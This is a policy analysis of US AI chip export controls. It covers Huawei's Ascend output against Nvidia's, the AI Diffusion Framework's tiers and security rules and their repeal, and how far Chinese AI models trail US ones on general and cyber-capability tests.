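To estimate the HBM stockpile, Epoch starts with 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, or 208 million gigabytes, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of that, about 166 million. It then subtracts what the chips of late 2024 and 2025 used, with one in five lost in packaging. That leaves about 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses. Epoch adds another 150,000 910Cs for HBM smuggled in 2025. It infers the smuggled amounts from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and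 calls that part of the estimate "highly speculative".

Epoch's total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026. According to an earlier Bloomberg report, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend products. Current chips use two dies each, so that is enough for at most 800,000 of them, about half of Epoch's total. The same report described 600,000 910Cs as roughly double the 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for that year, compared with SemiAnalysis's 653,000. The Bloomberg die figures also include Huawei's existing stock and its own guesses about yield, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

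Huawei's one relevant public claim fits either estimate. In September 2026 it announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, which would be about 384,000 chips if each held 384.

Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's estimates are also not fully independent, because Epoch takes its figures for CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis. The estimates of unit numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that would not change the comparison with Nvidia much. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, and they are far more powerful than Huawei's. Nvidia's output would equal the computing power of 23 million H100s, while Huawei's would equal 880,000, or less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

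Other Chinese designers contribute less than Huawei. Cambricon, the best known, is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it needs the same SMIC wafers and scarce HBM as Huawei. Epoch attributes about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces to Huawei, which would put the national total at the equivalent of around 1.1 million H100s, or 5% of Nvidia's total.

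### SMIC's yields

A foundry's yield is the share of its dies that work. SMIC does not have to disclose its yield for AI chips, and Patel and colleagues call it "poor" without giving a percentage. JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* suggest that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three for a similar TSMC chip.

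The share of dies that work falls sharply as die size increases. If defects occur at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch's illustration assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

Huawei seems to have responded to this by using smaller dies. Each of the 910C's two dies measures about 665 square millimetres, whereas those of the Ascend 950 measure about 400. Under Epoch's illustrative defect density, the change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. Since more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, SMIC would get about three times as many working ones. Actual yields are probably higher, because makers can sell an AI chip with a few faulty sections switched off. However, the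 950 has less computing power. Its TPP is about half that of an H100, while Epoch's totals imply almost 80% for the 910C. The 950 does handle the 8-bit format that many AI models now use better than the 910C.

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity would grow from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and expected that dies would no longer be the main shortage. But the quality of SMIC's process is not catching up. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

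### The shortage of memory

In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography or on access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that the shortage was in HBM. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei's output would therefore fall.

Epoch's figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is almost the same. Huawei's total still rises in Epoch's estimate because half of it is 950PRs, which do not use HBM. Their memory supplies 1.6 terabytes of data a second, against 4 for the 950DT. Huawei intends them for processing the prompt, the first stage of answering a question, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Generating the answer needs less arithmetic and more memory traffic. Patel and colleagues' dismissal of slower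 memory as unsuitable for leading language models now looks too sweeping, though it is still a fair description of a 950PR working alone.

Even 240,000 may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT's advanced HBM3E was reportedly in risk production, an early run before a process is fully qualified, and the prospectus for its share sale listed no HBM project. Huawei ships chips with what it calls its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer. Two days after the Tom's Hardware article, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of current Korean products, but the plan includes no output figures.

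CXMT is well funded and technically capable. It earned a net profit of 132 billion yuan (about $19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 and makes up-to-date ordinary memory without EUV machines. HBM is harder to make because the manufacturer must also thin the DRAM dies, drill thousands of vertical connections through them and stack them without ruining any.

### Ascend chips against Nvidia's systems

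Epoch compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, the strongest version of its Blackwell generation. The B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, nearly seven times the 950DT's 2 quadrillion, and its memory is twice as fast. Epoch assumes prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, at which the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. If Huawei has since raised its price by 60% because of component shortages, as Inc. Russia reported, the 950DT offers less memory speed per dollar than this comparison suggests.

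Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 processors in one rack. A press report relayed by TrendForce (2025) put the 910C at 60% of an H100's performance, which would make a CloudMatrix equal to about 230 H100s. The 80% implied by Epoch's totals would make it equal to about 300. Seventy-two B300s equal about 245 H100s by TPP, so on paper the Huawei system roughly matches one Nvidia rack, with more than five times as many chips.

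The larger system uses more electricity and space and is less reliable. It has several hundred more processors to power, and the optical links between its racks use more energy and fail more often than the copper wires within a rack. Each chip also exchanges data at 0.4 terabytes a second, compared with 0.9 in Nvidia's rack. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips tend to fall further short of their rated speed. Power is a serious cost for any operator, but it limits the total amount of computing less than the supply of chips does, and a buyer who cannot get Nvidia's products may accept the higher power use.

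Huawei plans to double its chips' computing power with each generation and has brought its Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027. Epoch still expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17.5 to one that year, because Nvidia is also moving to new chips and can have them made in better factories.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls gave China the motive and the customers to build its own chip industry, and this concern also figured in the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. But China already had this ambition before the controls, as its 2014 plan shows. BIS writes that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. BIS has an obvious interest in that account, but Huawei also had reason to make chips before 2022, because it lost access to many American suppliers when the United States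 put it on the Entity List in 2019.

China's effort to make its own chips grew after the US controls. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer, according to Patel and colleagues. It also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion, which is going into factories dedicated to Huawei. Beijing has told chipmakers to use Chinese tools for half of their new capacity. BIS cites Chinese subsidies and new plants as responses to its restrictions. It is hard to explain all this by the 2014 plan alone.

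But more effort has not yet produced many chips. Epoch estimates that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Patel and colleagues calculated that if Huawei had enough HBM for every die that Chinese factories could supply, it could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000. This calculation supports the HBM control, but it assumes that Chinese customers would want 5 million 910Cs. Many of them would have preferred Nvidia's chips if the United States had allowed the sales.

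The substitution argument is therefore much stronger against the limits on selling finished chips than against the controls on chipmaking. The sales limits send Chinese customers to Huawei, while the tool and HBM controls restrict how many customers Huawei can supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, half of Epoch's estimate for that model in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms' share of their home market for AI chips to rise from under 50% in 2025 to 86% by 2030, according to reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. But that share would rise even with modest Chinese output if Nvidia sold less.

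The HBM control will probably be the first to become less effective. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as CXMT expands. This counts only Chinese-made supply for Huawei. Over the same period, Epoch expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3 times Huawei's to 9 times, because Nvidia will by then be making mostly its more powerful Rubin Ultra chips. The lithography controls keep Huawei from matching the density of TSMC's transistors, so it plans to stack two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. US export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines this requires, but Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

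## The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 and its security rules for foreign data centres

Because China makes so few AI chips, American officials care a great deal about where Nvidia's chips go, including those sold to friendly countries. Between October 2024 and January 2025 the Biden administration wrote the first rules on where in the world companies could build large AI data centres. BIS never enforced the main part, the AI Diffusion Framework, and repealed it in November 2026.

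### Approving a data centre in advance

The October 2023 rule required a licence to ship advanced chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia. Because a big data centre receives its chips over months or years, its suppliers might have to apply for licences repeatedly. BIS's validated end-user programme already let suppliers ship to some buyers in China and India without a separate licence for each delivery. In a rule published on 2 October 2024, BIS opened the programme to data centres.

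Under the revised terms of January 2025, applicants had to list the items they meant to buy and describe their dealings with governments or armed forces in Macau and the D:5 countries (BIS, 2025). They also had to explain how they would keep Chinese equipment out of the data centre and how they trained their staff in export-control law. Companies seeking approval for a single country had to name their current and potential customers as well.

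An approved company had to report to BIS twice a year and let officials inspect its records on site. It could use the chips only in its own approved data centres. If BIS turned a company down, its suppliers could still apply for ordinary licences.

The programme set no limit on how many chips a country could accumulate. BIS added one three months later.

### Three groups of countries

BIS released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Under the framework, anyone sending chips of the stronger class, 3A090.a, or computers containing them to any country needed a licence. Exceptions depended on where the buyer was located and where it or its parent company had its headquarters. Lawyers soon described the result as three tiers.

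The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Sellers could ship chips to these places without a licence if the buyer also had its headquarters in the top tier and signed a certificate. The buyer had to promise in the certificate not to pass the chips to companies outside the tier or rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models.

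The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS continued to presume denial for them, and for their companies wherever they operated.

The middle tier included all other countries, more than 100 in total, among them 17 of the European Union's 27 members, Switzerland, Israel and India. Because the location of a company's headquarters counted as well as the chips' destination, a Polish company needed a licence for any large order even if the chips were going to its data centre in Germany.

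### How many chips a country could import

BIS gave each middle-tier country an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for 49,924 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. BIS would presume approval for licences up to that amount and refuse applications beyond it. It would raise a country's allocation by up to 100% if the government gave the United States security assurances.

All the buyers in a country shared its allocation. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or similar contract, and licences generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. These terms made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation for a project that might never happen.

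The low-volume exception let a company outside the bottom tier receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. These chips did not count towards the national allocation, which covered only chips that BIS had licensed.

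### Companies approved to build abroad

The framework split the data-centre programme into two kinds of approval, and companies with either kind could build outside the national allocations.

A universal validated end-user was a company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. It could build in any country outside the bottom tier, with no limit on its total number of chips, but it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in middle-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days, but an approved company had to give 180 days' notice before it sent chips to a new site.

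National validated end-users could come from any country outside the bottom tier. Each approval covered one company in one country, with a limit that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 1,582.5 million at the end of that year and 5,064 million in 2027. At 15,825 TPP per H100, these limits equal exactly 40,000, 100,000 and 320,000 chips, so BIS seems to have set them in H100s and converted them to TPP. By 2027, a single approved company could have had more than six times as many H100s in a country as that country's entire ordinary allocation.

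These approvals also gave Washington a way to negotiate with governments. One provision allowed the United States to seek assurances from the host government before approving a national validated end-user. A separate annex made middle-tier applicants eligible for this status only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could withdraw the approval if either government cancelled the arrangement.

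### A Polish company orders 100,000 H100s

Suppose that in 2025 a Polish company with no foreign parent wanted 100,000 H100s for a data centre near Warsaw. The chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 1,582.4 million.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million a year per buyer | 1,699 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for all of Poland, 2025–2027 | 49,924 |
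| Ordinary licences, if Poland gave assurances | 1,580 million for all of Poland, 2025–2027 | 99,848 |
| National validated end-user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million for the company | 100,006 |

Supplying the data centre through the low-volume exception would take almost 59 years. Ordinary licences would provide half the chips, and only if no other company in Poland had ordered any. Even if the Polish government obtained a doubled allocation, the company would be 152 chips short. It could in principle make up the difference with a low-volume order, but other Polish buyers would then get no licences until at least 2028.

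The remaining option is approval as a national validated end-user. The company's limit would be 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 in the third and 100,000 in the fourth, so it could fill the data centre by the end of the year without using any of Poland's allocation. But it would have to meet the full set of security conditions, and Poland would need an arrangement with the US government.

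An American cloud company could instead build the data centre as a universal validated end-user and rent it to Polish customers. Because of the 7% limit, the company would need AI computing power equal to about 1.43 million H100s worldwide, at least 714,000 of them in the United States. Very few companies had that much computing power in 2025. For a middle-tier country that wanted a large data centre soon, the framework therefore favoured a deal between governments or one of the biggest American firms.

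### The security conditions

Both kinds of validated end-user had to accept an annex of 19 numbered conditions. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with the conditions on cyber security and personnel.

The baseline for computer security was FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold its unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion-detection system around its perimeter, with a response time of 15 minutes. The building also had to meet parts of the Defense Department's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The company needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, as well as hardware and software to detect tampering.

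Some of these conditions protected model weights, because the framework also controlled the weights of the most powerful AI models that developers kept private. The company had to keep such weights on machines that no other organisation used. It had to work out how much data each connection to those machines legitimately needed to send, and block anything beyond that. If someone could copy out the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the company could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one for sending prompts to the model. Copying a trillion-byte file in six months takes a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

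The company had to check anyone with unescorted access to the data centre against US sanctions lists. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, and look more closely at people who had worked for companies based there. It also had to run a programme to detect insider threats. These conditions might be hard to meet in a country with a large Chinese-trained workforce, although the annex did not exclude people because of their nationality.

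The conditions on ownership and supply chains were even stricter. A validated end-user could not have ties to military or military-intelligence organisations that BIS restricts, and it had to report most investments from D:5 countries. It also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in those countries, so a company that relied on Huawei's Ascend chips could not qualify. For each delivery, the company and its supplier needed a security plan that covered the choice of carrier, protection against theft and an inspection on arrival. The company had to report any loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days.

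Companies had to send BIS two sets of half-yearly reports, due on different dates. One listed the chips at each site and any that the company had lost, damaged or resold. The other covered chips received under the programme and, for national validated end-users, the data centre's customers. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would prove that chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from secure servers nearby. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status and be refused chips or licences in future.

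The conditions were strict but left two gaps. They applied to validated end-users, so buyers using the ordinary allocation or the low-volume exception did not automatically have to meet them. BIS could still attach terms to individual licences. The conditions also did not generally stop commercial Chinese companies from renting chips to run AI models or to train less powerful ones. In November 2026, BIS tried to limit such renting.

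### The case for the framework

BIS argued that AI models would make it easier for people without expertise to build chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyber-attacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits in health care, education and food supply "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". On this reasoning, the United States could let AI spread abroad as long as the companies running the data centres had shown they could protect the chips and models. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says the framework was also meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The limits of 25%, 7% and 50% directly served that purpose.

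National allocations addressed a weakness of case-by-case licensing. Officials who review each sale separately can approve a hundred that are harmless individually but together give a country a very large amount of computing power, which it might later share with China.

The size of the allocations suggests that BIS was trying to limit each country's share of the world's computing power more than to prevent particular models. The controls on model weights began at 10^26 training operations, which Perkins Coie puts at roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models at the time. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the 1,699 H100s allowed under the low-volume exception would need almost five years to reach that figure, while a full national allocation would need about 58 days. The exception was therefore safe by BIS's own measure, but a middle-tier country could still have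 trained a controlled model by using all its chips.

### Objections from industry, allies and the new administration

Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions would push countries to get their AI technology from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. China could not have supplied many of these countries in 2025. Replacing a single country's 50,000 H100s would have taken about 62,500 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, if each has 80% of an H100's computing power. That is almost a tenth of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei made that year, and Chinese customers wanted them too. The argument is stronger in the long run, because a country that builds its first data centres around Huawei's software may stay with it once Huawei can make more chips.

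Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the framework had sent a message to 120 nations that they "couldn’t necessarily count on us". Microsoft was one of the few companies big enough to benefit from universal status, so its opposition is harder to dismiss as self-interest than Nvidia's. Smith's remark suggests that customers worried less about the exact limits than about whether Washington might change them. BIS had planned to review the allocations every year after 2027.

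Middle-tier governments objected strongly to their placement. The European Commission said the framework would "undermine U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries" by treating them as second-tier, and that EU members posed no security risk. The framework also conflicted with the EU's single market. Under the certificate that top-tier buyers signed, a German company needed BIS's permission to move its own chips to its own site in Poland.

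According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), some industry leaders expected the framework to damage American competitiveness, while others praised it for keeping advanced AI from US adversaries.

The Trump administration objected mainly to the framework's cost and complexity. The Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would have "stifled American innovation". Perkins Coie, which was advising companies on how to comply, also thought it was arguably the most complex set of export controls BIS had ever issued. But the administration had few objections to the framework's goal. Jeffery Kessler, who heads BIS, wanted to share AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries, which was also the framework's aim. The administration wanted a simpler method than published quotas for every country,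 but did not say what it would be.

### Unenforced but still the law

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that BIS would not enforce the framework and would replace it. President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, where several American companies were seeking AI deals. BIS also published new guidance on Chinese chips that day. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that this guidance treated the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation of US export controls. Mondaq describes milder guidance, under which using the chips "risks violating" the rules.

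The announcement did not repeal the framework, because repeal requires a new regulation, and BIS did not issue one for 18 months. In one version of its press release the Commerce Department said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), its decision of 12 May 2026, the office concluded that it was. The department should therefore have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress, which could have voted to reject it. The office also found that the framework was still legally in effect.

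The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the framework even though BIS was not enforcing it, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Prosecuting a company for relying on BIS's announcement would have been hard to justify, but companies could not rule it out.

The uncertainty was most serious for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which had needed a licence since November 2023. The framework removed the strongest class of chips from the text of that requirement because its new worldwide licence rule already covered them. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide rule, a seller who read only the amended text could conclude that Nvidia's best chips no longer needed a licence for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. BIS rejected that reading in guidance on 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's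 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the pause covered only the framework's new destination rules and left the 2023 requirement in force.

The guidance came more than a year after the announcement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, took it as a sign that American firms had already been selling restricted chips to Chinese subsidiaries. FDD (2026) blamed the Commerce Department for partly suspending the controls. The guidance alone does not prove that these sales happened, but the drafting shows how they could have.

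### Repeal in November 2026

The administration tried to write a replacement before it repealed the framework. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* relays a Reuters report that the draft would have based its conditions on the size of each data centre. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had quick approval, and customers placing larger orders would have had to allow American inspections. Clusters of 200,000 or more would probably have needed an agreement between governments, and their operators would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. A US official told Reuters that the proposal never got beyond an early draft. Meanwhile, the administration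 negotiated separate agreements with the Gulf states.

The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 repealed the framework, which BIS noted "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The earlier licence requirements by country are back, according to Morrison Foerster. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says they covered about 40 countries before BIS added five more. The repeal also removed the national allocations and the limits on where American companies may place their computing power. It does not by itself end the data-centre programme of October 2024, which came from a separate rule.

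WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) predicts that the new rule will affect more companies than the framework would have, because its threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the old low-volume limit. But the low-volume limit applied to all the chips a company imported in a year, while the new threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Under the new rule, the Polish company could import all 100,000 H100s without a licence if it had no such customers. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms may still change.

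## What Chinese AI developers achieved under the controls

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released the language model V3. A month later it released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, so anyone could download and run them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, rates R1 at 139 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days later, at 141. DeepSeek could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so its results started an argument about whether the controls worked.

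### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

DeepSeek stated in its V3 technical report that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek's report said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, though many people took it as the full cost of the model. The figure also excluded salaries. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power of a whole development programme. At that share, DeepSeek would have used at least 14 million chip-hours, which would cost at least $28 million at the same rental rate.

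People drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Gupta and Reddie cite R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as strong models trained on chips that complied with the export rules, and conclude that a fixed limit on hardware does not reliably limit what a country can develop. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) saw the same episode as a reason for stricter licensing. Drawing on Nvidia's internal records, its chairman wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of the H800 and so undermined the controls. Supporters of the controls can also point to a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

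Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence until BIS tightened its limits in late 2023, and DeepSeek released V3 about 13 months after that. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence about the 2022 rule, which BIS had already judged too loose. It is little evidence about the 2023 rule, because that rule's effects would show only as the H800s aged and Chinese developers could not replace them with anything better.

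R1 also had less practical effect than the publicity suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, but that two Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### How many months behind

Most comparisons in 2026 are between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which their developers keep private. This is roughly a comparison of China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai (the maker of GLM) and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi). The match is imperfect because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, while OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models.

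Epoch AI estimates the lag with its index and with a separate one for hacking skills, and reports the hacking result in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated figures for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026.

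| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
| GLM-5.2, cyber tasks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, Epoch's general index | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

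The last two rows describe the same model and differ because of the choice of tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whose makers choose its weights by hand. Epoch instead fits one statistical model to all the results. It estimates each test's difficulty and how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, so a high score on an easy test counts for little. In Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, but none of the tests covered hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3's early results were worse than those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

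Even Epoch's four-month estimate may understate how far open models lag. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Developers can also train towards public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions the developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The paper cautions that some of this difference may arise because the outside companies that host open models for private testing do not always run them at full quality.

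At the other extreme, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the performance gap between the US and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). This contradicts Epoch's figures less directly than it seems to, because a small difference in score can represent months of work.

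All of these figures measure how long ago the leading American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. Catching up with the current American models could take a different amount of time. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its April 2026 release, if both countries continue at their recent pace.

### Tests of hacking skill

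The cyber results deserve more weight than most, because government testers with no stake in the models produced them and because BIS cites cyber-attacks among its reasons for the controls. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in this comparison, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months.

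In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had ever recorded, and the narrower gap does not show that open models will soon repeat them. The first test came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind:

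| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run its own code | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

(The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.) The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is uncertain because it rests on a single test. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its one success in ten means that a model anyone can download can now break into a small, poorly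 defended network by itself, once someone gives it a way in.

### Each country's share of computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, as of October 2026, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate is based on customs records and figures for domestic production. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI systems. Their figure is higher than Epoch's combined 82% partly because it includes the many chips that American companies own in other countries.

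Other Epoch estimates agree with the 10%. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which it calls roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide sales by the same date at about 20 million. Epoch also guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, so all of China's companies, universities and government bodies may have had little more than half the computing power of three American developers.

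The gap in computing capacity between the largest Chinese and American sites is even wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Ascend chips in Huawei's Inner Mongolia data centre are equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest.

All the Chinese figures could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower-bound estimates because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers. The H100-equivalent is also a crude unit, because it compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory, networking and software, where Huawei's chips are better than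 Nvidia's in some respects and worse in others. But for undercounting to explain the whole seven-to-one gap, China would need to have several times more chips than anyone has reported.

### What Chinese developers say, and which chips they use

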